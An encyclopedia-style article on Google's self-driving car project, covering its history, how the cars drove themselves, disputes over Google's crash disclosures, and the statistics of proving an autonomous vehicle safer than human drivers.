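# Google's self-driving car project and its comparison with human drivers

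## What the Google self-driving car project was

The Google self-driving car project was a research programme that Google ran from January 2009 to December 2016 to build cars that need no human driver. Its engineers fitted ordinary cars with sensors and computers, later built a small car of their own, and tested both on public roads, mostly in California. In December 2016 the project became Waymo, a company under Google's parent, Alphabet, which now runs a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat. During the test years Google said that its cars drove more safely than people do. Checking that claim requires a count of crashes and a count of miles for both Google's cars and human drivers, and both counts turned out to be open to dispute. Waymo's present safety figures still depend on them.

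### From the desert races to Google

The project grew out of three races for driverless vehicles that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, staged in 2004, 2005 and 2007. Chris Urmson was technical lead of Carnegie Mellon University's teams in these races and later a leader of Google's team. In *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, Urmson traces the races to a law for fiscal year 2001 that called for a third of US military ground vehicles to run unmanned by 2015. In the first race, the competitors got 7 miles into a 150-mile desert course. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile race, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010), and Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won. The vehicles did not have to deal with moving traffic in the desert. When Stanley caught up with a Carnegie Mellon car, the organisers paused the slower car so that Stanley only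 had to pass a stationary object.

The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, added traffic, made up of other robots and cars with professional drivers. The competing cars had to cover 60 miles on a disused air force base in Victorville, California, keeping to their lanes and giving way at junctions. Six finished, with Carnegie Mellon first and Stanford second. Urmson writes that two tools proved valuable there: detailed digital maps and a new laser scanner from Velodyne, whose spinning head carried 64 lasers and took over a million distance measurements a second. The base was still much simpler than a city. In *Chris Urmson*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Urmson recalled that it had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and that the system "only had to work for 60 miles", whereas engineers now want one that will drive for half a million.

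Google hired many of the people from these teams. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's, was already working there on Street View, its collection of street-level photographs. Thrun doubted that self-driving cars were close until Google's co-founder Larry Page told him to work on them, according to CleanTechnica's 2018 review of Lawrence Burns's book *Autonomy*. A 2008 television stunt had also helped. Another Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, converted a Toyota Prius that carried a pizza across the San Francisco Bay Bridge under police escort. Thrun started the project, known internally as Chauffeur, with about a dozen engineers, and Urmson ran it from day to day, Burns writes in *Autonomy* (2018). By October 2010 the team had grown to roughly 15, eight of them with ties to Carnegie Mellon.

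### The two first goals

Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin gave the team two targets. The first was to drive 100,000 miles autonomously on public roads. The second, which became known as the 1,000-mile challenge, was to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without a person taking over.

The mileage target was large for its time, though accounts differ on how large. Dmitri Dolgov worked on Stanford's 2007 car, joined Google's project at the start and is now Waymo's co-chief executive. In *Dmitri Dolgov*, a later episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called the target orders of magnitude more than anyone had driven. A June 2015 Google post, which GPS World quotes, put it at about ten times the previous best. The smaller multiple fits better with Urmson's history, in which research vehicles had already covered thousands of miles by 1997.

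The team chose the ten routes to be hard in different ways. One crossed all the bridges of the San Francisco Bay Area, and others followed mountain roads around Lake Tahoe or went through downtown Palo Alto. The routes also included the hairpins of Lombard Street in San Francisco and the 200-odd traffic lights on El Camino Real. An engineer pressed a button at the start, and the car then had to drive itself. The team finished its first route by December 2009 and its last in mid-2010, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat*, which presents archive footage of the drives. Dolgov remembers both goals together taking a little over a year and a half.

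Only the mileage target bears on crash statistics. A clean run of 100 miles shows that a car can complete the route once, but not how often it would fail if it drove the same route every day. Dolgov made a similar distinction between a prototype for learning about the problem and a product that engineers have to measure and improve. The mileage target did, however, allow human help. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute reported that by October 2010 Google's cars had driven more than 1,000 miles with no intervention and more than 140,000 with a little. Nearly all of the mileage that Google later accumulated was also driven with a person at hand to correct mistakes.

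### How the cars drove themselves

In a safety report, Waymo (2020) divides driving into four questions: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? The cars from the test years used the same approach with cruder equipment and software.

Before a car drove itself in an area, Google employees drove there by hand and recorded the surroundings. Google used the recording to build a map with lane lines, kerb heights, bridges and the height of each traffic signal above the ground, as it explained in a monthly report on the project (Google, 2016). When testing moved to Austin, Texas, the team had to collect new examples of traffic lights, because many there are horizontal and dimmer than those in Mountain View, Google's home town. The map also helped with more than navigation. *How Google's Self-Driving Car Works* (Gianchandani, 2011) notes that a car can more easily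 tell a pedestrian from a pole or mailbox by comparing its live measurements with an earlier recording, in which the pole or mailbox already appears. Because of this mapping, the cars drove themselves only in places that Google had chosen and prepared, while the human drivers they were compared with had no such restriction.

To use the map, the car had to find its position on it, and satellite positioning was too coarse. *ELC* (Edge, 2013), an account of a talk by the Google engineer Andrew Chatham, gives the satellite error as 5 metres on a good day and 30 metres at other times. Even 5 metres is wider than a traffic lane. The software therefore matched sensor readings against the map, which had a resolution of 10 centimetres.

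Three kinds of sensor then supplied a picture of the surroundings:

- The laser scanner on the roof, or lidar, sent out pulses of light and timed their return to work out distances. It turned ten times a second and produced about 100,000 points on each turn, each accurate to 5 centimetres. Rain weakened it.
- Radar was less precise but reached further. It could also measure how fast another vehicle was moving, from the shift in frequency of the returning waves. The early cars had four radars, on the front and rear bumpers.
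- Cameras picked out things with a known colour and shape, above all traffic lights.

The software used these measurements to identify cars, cyclists and pedestrians and to predict where each would go next. Urmson writes that the predictions came from machine learning on hundreds of thousands of miles of recorded driving. The type of road user matters for prediction because a pedestrian is slower than a cyclist but can change direction more suddenly.

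The last step was to choose a path and a speed. Chatham reduced most of it to two rules, which were to stay near the middle of the lane unless something is in the way, and to go no faster than the vehicle in front. A separate, very simple computer then operated the steering, brakes and accelerator. Some situations, such as four-way stops, needed more than these rules. Californian drivers are supposed to take turns there but often do not, so the engineers had to program the car to creep forward until the others let it through.

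In 2010 a trained operator sat in the driver's seat, ready to take the wheel, while a software engineer in the passenger seat watched the program run, according to eWeek's *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles*. The operator was part of the design as well as a precaution. Chatham said the car should hand control back to the human when something dirties or blocks a sensor, such as a bug on the window. As of February 2013 the cars had covered 400,000 miles, always with someone on board.

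### From Prius to Waymo

The first fleet consisted of seven Priuses and an Audi TT. In 2012 the team added a sport utility vehicle, the Lexus RX450h, according to *Waymo*, a history of the project by X, the Alphabet laboratory that housed it. The team initially concentrated on freeways, which are simpler than city streets, and a few Google employees used the cars to commute. Around 2013 the team switched from developing a system that helps a human driver to developing one that replaces the driver.

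That decision led to the small, rounded prototype that Google presented in May 2014 and nicknamed Firefly. Google designed it without a steering wheel or pedals, but the first ones on public roads had both. Hackett (2015) reported before their debut that they would have a removable steering wheel and pedals and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. In a blog post that July, Google (2015) confirmed that they were driving in Mountain View with safety drivers on board. By the end of January 2016, the fleet had 33 prototypes and 22 Lexuses. Both types count toward the same mileage total, but a car that never exceeds 25 miles per hour faces different dangers from one that can use a freeway.

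In 2015 a Firefly made a few trips in Austin with no steering wheel, pedals or employee inside. The passenger was Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, and the car followed a fixed route from a park to a doctor's office. Alphabet turned the project into Waymo in December 2016. Regular driving without a safety driver began in October 2017 in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, though Dolgov recalls that on many of the first day's rides someone still sat in the driver's seat but could not take over. Waymo gave driverless rides to a limited group of customers from 2019, and in October 2020 it became the first company to open such a service to the public. By the end of June 2026 Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles with no human driver, more than a hundred times Google's autonomous total when the project was renamed.

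### The terms, and the comparison as a formula

Google's monthly reports divided its mileage into autonomous and manual miles. A car was in *autonomous mode* when the software was driving and the person in the driver's seat was not touching the controls, and in *manual mode* when that person was driving. Autonomous mode covers all driving in which software steers, brakes and accelerates, whether or not somebody is ready to step in. *Driverless miles* are the autonomous miles driven with no one in the driver's seat.

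A *safety driver* is the trained employee in that seat who watches the software and takes over when needed. Google also used the terms "test driver" and "safety operator". A *disengagement* is the switch from autonomous mode to human control. Waymo (2017) describes it as a driver taking manual control, but the software can also start one, as in Chatham's example of the blocked sensor. Disengagements are distinct from crashes, and many have nothing to do with danger.

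A *crash rate* is the number of crashes that a group of vehicles is involved in, divided by the miles it drove, and usually stated per million miles. The crash rate of people, when it serves as the yardstick for a self-driving system, is the *human benchmark*. To ask whether the cars are safer than people is to divide one rate by the other:

**relative crash rate = (crashes of the self-driving cars ÷ miles they drove) ÷ (crashes of human drivers ÷ miles they drove)**

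A result of 1 means the cars and human drivers crash equally often. If the cars have two crashes per million miles and human drivers have four, the result is 0.5.

All four numbers in the formula depend on a choice. The cars' crashes can include every scrape or only those serious enough for a police report, and someone has to decide whether to count collisions that a safety driver prevented or that came just after a takeover. The choice of miles matters as much. VentureBeat reported that Brin, in June 2015, put the project's accidents so far at twelve. Google's first monthly report (2015) lists 1,011,338 miles in autonomous mode and 796,250 in manual mode. Twelve crashes come to about 6.6 per million miles over both modes, or about 11.9 over the autonomous miles alone. The second figure is right only if the software was driving in all twelve crashes.

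Police records omit many small crashes because drivers never report them, so the benchmark crash rate for human drivers depends on how researchers account for the missing crashes. Road type also affects the comparison. By October 2016, Google's cars had driven two million autonomous miles, 90 per cent of them on city streets, according to Fortune (2016), while a national average for human drivers also includes long freeway journeys, which have fewer crashes per mile.

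## What Google told the public, and what it left out

Google made the project public on Saturday, 9 October 2010, in a blog post by Sebastian Thrun. Thrun wrote that the cars had covered more than 140,000 miles and, in a line TechSmart quoted, that "our cars are never unmanned". The safety claims were predictions. Guynn reported in *Google is testing self-driving cars* that Google predicted such cars could save about 600,000 lives a year worldwide. Over the next five years, the company made firmer statements about its own record, and their wording determined which crashes and miles were counted.

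### From one crash to none "under computer control"

Reports in October 2010 mentioned a single crash. According to Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010), another driver had rear-ended a Google car waiting at a traffic light. The headline's "driverless" was wrong, since someone sat at the wheel throughout and sometimes helped. In its first monthly report, in June 2015, Google dated the crash to May 2010 and listed the car as being in manual mode, so an employee was driving and the crash had no bearing on the software.

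In August 2011 the car blog Jalopnik published a photograph of a Google Prius that had apparently hit another Prius near the company's headquarters. A Google spokesperson replied that a person had been driving manually and that the cars had covered 160,000 autonomous miles "without incident", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google's self-driving car is in an accident but human was driving* (2011). CBS News' *Google self-driving car crash caused by human error* quotes Google as regretting that "a Google driver recently caused a minor accident", and mentions other reports of a five-car collision. In the 2015 list, Google described hitting only one vehicle and added that the employee was running an errand.

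A year later Google used the distinction between human and software driving to make a safety claim. In *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels*, published in August 2012, it reported more than 300,000 miles of testing and wrote that "there hasn't been a single accident under computer control".

Google's claim excludes the two crashes that happened while a person was driving. But the 300,000 miles may include miles driven by a person, because Google called them "testing" and did not say how many the software drove. The claim also excludes near misses, because it counts only accidents. Taken literally, it is consistent with Google's later list of crashes, in which both crashes before August 2012 happened in manual mode. The first crash in autonomous mode happened in October 2012, when another vehicle ran into a Prius stopped at a traffic light in Mountain View.

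### A takeover just before the collision

A safety driver who sees a collision coming may grab the wheel. If the car still crashes, the crash did not happen "under computer control", even if the software created the danger a second earlier.

Google's list includes a crash of this kind, although the software had made no mistake. In February 2015 a Lexus was driving itself along El Camino Real when another car rolled through a stop sign on a side street. The software began to brake, and the safety driver reacted by taking manual control just before the other car struck the Lexus near its right rear wheel. Google recorded the Lexus as in manual mode. In a March 2013 crash, the safety driver took the wheel just as another vehicle veered into the car's side at 63 miles per hour, and Google recorded autonomous mode. Judging by these two entries, Google seems to have recorded the mode based on who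 had control when the vehicles touched.

That practice fits California's legal definitions, under which a car is in autonomous mode only while no one in the driver's seat has active physical control. But it is a poor guide to what the software did, because the seconds before a collision matter more than the instant of contact. Google's list has only twelve crashes, six in each mode, over 1,011,338 autonomous and 796,250 manual miles, so the classification of a single crash can also change the comparison between them. The table shows the crash rates with the February 2015 crash counted as autonomous and as manual.

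| How the February 2015 crash is counted | Autonomous mode | Manual mode |
|---|---|---|
| As manual, as Google did | 6 crashes, 5.9 per million miles | 6 crashes, 7.5 per million miles |
| As autonomous | 7 crashes, 6.9 per million miles | 5 crashes, 6.3 per million miles |

The software has a lower crash rate than the employees by Google's count but a higher one by the other count. Twelve crashes are too few to tell which drove better.

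### What forced more disclosure

Until September 2014, Google decided which crashes to make public. In May 2014, the project's leader acknowledged to reporters three crashes since testing began, according to an Associated Press report that Talking Points Memo published as *AP Finds Google Hadn’t Made Public Self-Driving Car Accidents*. Google's 2015 list includes seven up to that point. Three of the seven happened in autonomous mode, so the leader may have been counting only those, but the Associated Press did not say which three the leader meant.

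California then made reporting compulsory. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had written rules for testing self-driving cars, which took effect on 16 September 2014 (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.48*). Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprints them in full. A company had ten days to report any accident "originating from the operation of the autonomous vehicle" that damaged property or injured or killed someone, if its vehicle was "in any manner involved". The report had to describe fully how the accident happened.

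The rule was broader than Google's own wording. It defined an autonomous vehicle as one equipped to drive itself, "whether or not the technology is engaged", so a company also had to report crashes in manual mode, including those where the driver took over at the last second. The rules also required a yearly report of disengagements and of the miles each car drove in autonomous mode.

These reports went to the state but not to the public. The DMV told the Associated Press that California law made collision reports confidential. On 11 May 2015 the AP nevertheless reported, with the help of an unnamed person familiar with the reports, that four of the nearly 50 self-driving cars with state permits had crashed since September. Three were Google's, and the fourth belonged to the parts supplier Delphi. The software had been driving in two of the crashes and a person in the other two, one of which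 was Delphi's. Judging by Google's later list, the other was the El Camino Real collision, so the public first heard of it as a crash under human control.

Google told the Associated Press that its cars had been in "a handful of minor fender-benders" since September, all due to human error and inattention, but would not discuss them in detail. The Associated Press noted that three crashes in about 140,000 miles looked high compared with the national rate of 0.3 reported property-damage crashes per 100,000 miles. Google replied that perhaps 5 million minor accidents a year go unreported.

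Chris Urmson, who by then directed the project, published a fuller answer the same day. Google gave its total only after the Associated Press had published, according to an update to KQED's *California's Self-Driving Future Starts Off With a Few Fender-Benders*. Womack (2015), in *Google Says Self-Driving Cars Blameless in 11 Accidents in 6 Years*, reports that Urmson's post appeared on Backchannel, a technology site. Silicon Republic's *Google self-driving car only involved in 11 minor accidents* quotes his central claim, that the cars had been in 11 minor accidents over 1.7 million miles of autonomous and manual driving, with "light damage, no injuries". Urmson added that "not once was the self-driving car the cause of the accident". Other vehicles had hit Google's cars from behind seven times.

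Urmson disclosed much more than Google had before, but his claim combined the mileage from all driving with a denial of blame that holds only for self-driving. Software drove only about a million of the 1.7 million miles, GeekWire reported. A Google employee driving one of the cars had run into a stopped car in August 2011, so the denial is true only if "the self-driving car" means a car that is driving itself at the time. Readers who took the term to mean any of Google's vehicles would have wrongly concluded that none had caused a crash in 1.7 million miles. DW's *Google's self-drive crash rate* also quotes Urmson as writing that the software could sometimes act "earlier and faster than an alert human driver". That remark is about reactions and includes no crash rate for the software or for human drivers.

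### The monthly reports

Google also promised in May 2015 to publish regular reports. When a questioner pressed Sergey Brin about the crashes at the annual shareholder meeting, he defended the company's silence as a way to protect the identities of the people involved, according to *Google will now tell everyone when its driverless cars are in a crash* (Geier, 2015). He also told shareholders that Google had already disclosed most of the relevant information, according to *Google releases more details on self-driving car accidents* (Associated Press, 2015). Two days later, on 5 June, the first monthly report gave the dates, places and circumstances of all the crashes since 2009, by then twelve, most of which the company had never published.

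For each crash, the report gave the mode and a short description of the damage. Google included trivial contacts. One of the twelve crashes happened in April 2015, when a passing car's mirror brushed a sensor on a waiting Lexus and damaged nothing. The report also split the mileage by mode, so readers could work out a crash rate for the software alone. But the report was also publicity, and before the list of crashes Google described street scenes in which the car behaved well. In one, the car yielded at night to a cyclist riding against the traffic, and Google remarked that a human driver would have found the situation very hard to see. The report did not give the number of disengagements or near misses.

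The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog wanted the official reports instead. "It's Google's version and they want us to take their word for it," said John Simpson, the group's privacy director (Autoblog, 2015). The Associated Press had asked Google and the DMV for those reports, and both refused on privacy grounds, although Delphi had shared its own crash report. By October 2015, documents on the California crashes were public (Wieczner, 2015, *Why self-driving cars are crashing*).

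The official documents addressed only part of Simpson's objection, because the rule has the company write the report. When a Google car hit the side of a bus in February 2016, the public account came from a form that Google had written and submitted, according to DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (2016). Google accepted some responsibility for that crash. But unlike a blog post, a state form has a deadline, and the company cannot leave out damaging crashes.

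Reporting mileage has remained more voluntary than reporting crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, noted in 2026 that the United States has no national requirement to report mileage. Waymo publishes its own figures, but other companies with highly automated vehicles release very limited ones or none, according to IIHS.

### The New Yorker account

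In October 2018 the journalist Charles Duhigg gave a very different account of the project's early years in a *New Yorker* profile of Anthony Levandowski, the engineer behind the pizza-carrying Prius. Former Google executives told Duhigg that there had been "more than a dozen accidents, at least three of which were serious". Levandowski had run the project's hardware work, but by the time the profile appeared he had left for Uber, and Waymo had sued Uber over trade secrets.

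The longest episode dates from 2011. Isaac Taylor, a Google executive, returned from paternity leave to learn that Levandowski had changed the cars' software so that they could drive on routes the project had ruled out. After a shouting match, Levandowski took Taylor for a ride in a Prius to show why the change was needed. Salon's *Google engineer triggered self-driving car accident that went unreported* quotes what Duhigg says happened next:

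- On a freeway, the Prius passed an on-ramp and boxed in a Toyota Camry that was trying to merge. A human driver could have slowed down to let it in, but the software had no provision for this, and the two cars sped on side by side.
- The Camry's driver swerved onto the right shoulder and then back to the left, apparently to avoid a guardrail. The Camry spun across the freeway into the median.
- Levandowski, who was acting as safety driver, swerved hard to avoid it. The movement injured Taylor's spine so badly that Taylor later needed several operations.

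The two men did not go back to check on the other driver. Nobody told the police that self-driving software had contributed to the crash, according to the passage quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Freeway Spinouts and Injuries* (2018). Levandowski later emailed colleagues a video of the near-collision with the subject line "Prius vs. Camry", as KQED's *Anthony Levandowski* recounts.

Duhigg also described a crash of one of the first test cars, nicknamed KITT. It braked suddenly because it could not distinguish a yellow traffic light from a red one, and a pickup truck ran into it. Two Google employees later sought medical treatment, and the car was damaged so badly that it never went back on the road.

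The evidence for these details is uneven. Google confirmed both crashes. A spokesperson called the Camry's "an unfortunate single-car accident" in which the other car had failed to yield. The spokesperson said that a report on KITT's crash had been submitted and that everyone involved had left the scene "on their own accord". Levandowski told Duhigg on the record that for someone whose job is to advance technology, "safety cannot be your No. 1 concern". However, the explanation that the software boxed in the Camry comes from unnamed "people with knowledge of events that day", and the overall count from unnamed former executives. Some of them may have had reasons to put Levandowski in a bad light. Google refused to show Duhigg the video or give the exact date and place, which could have helped settle the matter.

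### Whether Google's statements survive it

Read literally, the 2012 claim is consistent with the Camry crash. The Prius did not hit anything, and Levandowski was steering by the time it swerved. Either fact excludes the crash from the claim. But by Duhigg's account the software had created the danger, so a reader who took the claim to mean that the software had never contributed to an accident would have been misled. The August 2011 assurance that the cars had driven 160,000 miles "without incident" is harder to defend, because an incident need not involve a collision. Whether it was false depends on whether the freeway ride came before that August, and Google has withheld the date.

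The KITT crash could contradict the 2012 claim, since the software was braking, but that also depends on when the crash happened. Google lists two crashes in which another vehicle ran into a Prius at a traffic light. One happened in October 2012, in autonomous mode. If that was KITT, the claim was true when Google made it in August 2012. The other happened in May 2010, and Google recorded it as manual. If that was KITT, Google and Duhigg's source disagree about whether the software was driving. Google's list may also be incomplete and omit KITT's crash.

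The date of KITT's crash hardly matters for judging Urmson's statement of May 2015. If Duhigg's source described the crash correctly, the statement was wrong either way. If the crash was one of the 11 accidents, "light damage" was wrong, because the car never went back on the road, and "no injuries" is hard to reconcile with two employees seeking treatment. If it wasn't, there were more than 11 accidents. Google worded its first monthly report more cautiously, writing for most of the crashes that no injuries "were reported at the scene", which can be true even if people see a doctor later.

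Whether Urmson's denial of blame holds up also depends on how one interprets the Camry crash. If the Prius boxed the other car in, the self-driving car was at least part of the cause. Google says the Camry failed to yield, which would make the crash someone else's accident and explain why it is missing from the list. Google lists eight crashes before California's reporting rule took effect, but the former executives remember more than a dozen in the early days. They may have included events without contact. A former senior executive told Duhigg that on many occasions something happened because a Google car "drove erratically but never hit anyone".

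If the Camry crash had happened after September 2014, Google might have had to report it. The text of the rule covers a vehicle "in any manner involved" in an accident that injures someone or damages property. It does not mention contact, although The Truth About Cars describes the rule as covering contact between a self-driving car and another vehicle. Google could still have argued that the accident did not originate from the operation of its car. Google reported 36 collisions between the start of the rule and Duhigg's article, so much more is on record about the later years than about the earlier ones.

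### The forecasts

Google's forecasts are easier to check than its crash record. In October 2010, Robohub attributed to Thrun the view that deployment was more than eight years away. This second-hand forecast has held up well. Regular driving without a safety driver began seven years later, in October 2017, and Alphabet's *2017 Founders' Letter* told investors of "fully self-driving cars on public roads". Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, ten years after the forecast.

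Later statements were more hopeful, and some were vague about time. In the August 2012 post, Google announced that its employees would start commuting in the cars alone instead of in pairs. It said this brought the technology "one step closer to every commuter", but gave no year. The team soon stopped developing a system for drivers who stay at the wheel, and Google never released that car to commuters.

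In 2014 Google was more definite about its small prototypes, writing in *Just press go* that they would have no steering wheel or pedals "because they don't need them". The cars reached public roads in the summer of 2015, as scheduled in *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes*, but they still had a steering wheel and pedals.

Outsiders misjudged the pace in both directions. Fortune (2016) wrote in January of that year that Google's record made it easy to believe the company was about to deploy fleets, but warned that the software still had far to go. Five years later, Undark's *Book Review* (2021) said that nobody would be reading the book under review while riding in a fully autonomous vehicle. By then, anyone in the part of Phoenix that Waymo served had been able to ride in one for five months.

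The prediction of 600,000 lives saved a year has not come true. Saving that many would require self-driving cars to do much of the world's driving, and Waymo's cars still run only in selected areas.

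## How many miles a safety claim needs

In August 2012 Google reported more than 300,000 miles of testing without an accident under computer control. Crashes are rare enough that even a poor driver may go years without one, so a record without crashes is evidence of safe driving only if an average driver would probably have crashed over the same distance. That probability depends on the human crash rate and the number of miles.

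### The chance of a clean record

The standard tool is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of any number of rare events when they happen independently and at a constant average rate. If people crash once every 160,000 miles on average, they do not crash at regular intervals. Some have two crashes in that distance, and others drive 400,000 miles without any. At a rate of r crashes per mile, the chance of covering m miles with no crash is

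**chance of no crash = e^(−r × m)**

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and r × m is the expected number of crashes over the distance. A driver with one expected crash has a 37 per cent chance of having none. With two expected crashes the chance falls to 13.5 per cent, and with three to 5 per cent.

Rearranging the formula gives the distance a car must cover without a crash before its maker can claim, with confidence c, that it crashes less often than people do:

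**crash-free miles needed = −ln(1 − c) ÷ r**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(1 − c) is about 3, so the car must drive three times the average distance between human crashes without crashing. For 99 per cent, it must drive 4.6 times that distance. The same formula appears in ISO 21448, an international safety standard for assisted and automated driving, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). A confidence of 95 per cent means that a car no safer than human drivers would have at most a 5 per cent chance of driving the required distance without a crash. It does not mean that the car is 95 per cent likely to be safer.

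Bryant Walker Smith, then at Stanford Law School, applied the Poisson distribution to Google's cars in *Driving at Perfection* in March 2012. Smith started from rough estimates of 11 million crashes in 2009, reported and unreported, with an average of 1.7 vehicles in each, over three trillion miles. That is one crashed vehicle every 160,000 miles. Google's cars would have to cover 725,000 miles without a crash to show with 99 per cent confidence that they crash less often than conventional cars.

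The 725,000-mile figure is based on a rate of about 6.4 crashed vehicles per million miles, found by dividing −ln(0.01), or 4.605, by 725,000. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, lists the inputs as 18,705,600 crashed vehicles and 2,954 billion miles, which give 6.3. Only 45,435 vehicles were in fatal crashes, or one every 65 million miles, so a safety claim about fatal crashes alone needs 300 million miles.

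At 6.4 crashes per million miles, an average driver can expect 1.9 crashes in 300,000 miles. The chance of having none is e^(−1.9), or roughly 15 per cent, so about one average driver in seven would have matched Google's record by luck. Google's cars also did not meet Smith's condition that they drive "by themselves", because a safety driver could always step in.

The journalist Burkhard Bilger made a similar comparison in 2013. *On Google's self-driving car* quotes him as writing that the car had gone over 500,000 miles without causing a crash, "about twice as far" as a typical American drives before having one. Even an average driver has a 13.5 per cent chance of covering twice the average distance without a crash. The comparison is also uneven, because only the human average includes crashes that other people caused. By the time Bilger wrote, other vehicles had hit Google's cars at least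 twice while the cars were in autonomous mode.

### From crashes to deaths

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They started from the 32,719 road deaths in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate, they found that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, less than half of one per cent of the total needed.

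The required distance depends on whether deaths, crashes or vehicles are counted. The website Driverless Future objected that RAND had counted deaths, although one crash can kill several people. Using fatal crashes in 2015 instead, it calculated 291 million miles. Counting vehicles in fatal crashes, as Smith did, lowers the distance needed for 95 per cent confidence to about 195 million miles.

A human benchmark for a single company's fleet should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Counting crashes therefore makes human drivers look safer than they are and overstates how many miles self-driving cars must drive to support a safety claim.

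Driving that distance is now feasible. When Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, the safety engineer Philip Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo would need about 20 years to drive 300 million miles. By mid-2026 it had driven about nine-tenths of that. But the formula assumes the fleet has no fatal crashes, and even a very safe fleet may have one.

### Why a small improvement takes more miles than parity

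A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, with only a 5 per cent chance of none. A fleet 20 per cent safer would average 2.4 deaths, with a 9 per cent chance of none, so it would usually fail a test that required no deaths over that distance. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing, a fleet would need a fatality rate about 93 per cent below the human one.

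A test that allows for some deaths has to compare the cars' death count with the count expected from human drivers, and small counts vary too much by chance. If people would have had ten deaths over some distance and the cars had eight, the difference could easily be luck. Over ten times the distance, the counts would be about 100 and 80. Random variation grows only with the square root of the count, to about nine deaths for the cars, so the gap of 20 begins to be hard to explain by chance.

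Kalra and Paddock put this into a formula. If H is the human rate and A the improvement as a fraction, so that 20 per cent is 0.2, then

**miles needed = (1 − A) ÷ (A² × H) × 6.2**

The factor 6.2 applies to a test with 95 per cent confidence and 80 per cent power, which is the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Because A is squared, halving the improvement makes the distance more than four times as long. Showing a 20 per cent improvement in the fatality rate takes 11 billion miles, and showing a 5 per cent improvement takes 215 billion. The table compares the two kinds of test for different events.

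| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event happens | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Large improvements take far fewer miles to show than small ones. By the formula above, 10 million miles are enough to detect a rate of reported crashes about 43 per cent below the human rate. Paddock told the press that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability, according to Fortune (2016). That is true of deaths but too broad for crashes.

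### Whether the miles are representative

All these distances assume that the cars drive the same mix of roads, weather and traffic as the human drivers they are compared with. Smith asked for "representative" miles and did not know whether Google's were. A company can also raise its total with easy miles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), gives the example of empty roads, where the software does not have to deal with other road users. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and proposed a mathematical model of safe driving as an alternative to counting miles.

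The number of miles needed depends on the type of road. Driverless Future reports that interstate highways accounted for about a quarter of American driving in 2015 but only about 12 per cent of fatal accidents. The risk of a fatal accident per mile on an interstate was therefore about half the average. A fleet that tested only on interstates would need roughly twice as many miles, about 570 million, to support the same claim about deaths. If its engineers used the national average as their benchmark instead, they would overstate its safety.

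The human death rate also changes over time, and as it falls, the same claim takes more miles to prove. In 1994 there were 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate 173 million miles without a death would have been enough. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, adds that the human rate varies so much with circumstances that companies have an incentive to pick one that makes their cars look safer.

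### Software that changes during the test

The formula works only if the crash rate is constant, but Google kept changing its software. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) points out that the newest version had therefore not driven all the miles Google claimed. Most changes were presumably improvements, but a change can introduce a fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the strictest view, that testing must start again after a change to a single line of the code that plans the car's driving.

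Engineers must also begin a new test if the car does something dangerous enough that they have to modify it, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. They cannot extend the old test until the results look good, because that raises the chance of passing an unsafe car by luck.

Google's answer was simulation. When it changed the angle at which its cars turned left, it re-ran its "entire driving history of 2+ million miles" with the new turning pattern (Waymo, 2016). Such a replay can catch new mistakes in situations the cars have already met. But the recording contains only other drivers' responses to the old turns, and they may respond differently to the new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator can accurately predict one version's crash rate and still miss a rare, odd manoeuvre by the next version that confuses people on the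 road.

Engineers can also try to extrapolate from past improvement. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted several such models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. They found the models useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe enough. The latest change could break the trend and sharply raise the failure rate, and the models would not reflect this until the next failure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the overall rate might still stay steady, because a simple, separate safety system that can stop the car may prevent most crashes even while the main software changes.

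Restarting the count after every software update would leave too few miles to analyse, so Waymo pools most of its driverless miles across versions. It notes that recent miles make up most of the total because the service has grown. The pooled figure is a sound average for the service over the whole period, but the version now on the road could still be worse than that average.

### Crashes that are not independent

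Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so one defect can cause several crashes in a short time. If a fleet crashed as often as people overall, but in batches of five, the batches would be a fifth as frequent as separate crashes, and the chance of covering 300,000 miles without a crash would rise from 15 to 68 per cent. A clean record over that distance would then be much weaker evidence of the fleet's safety than the formula suggests.

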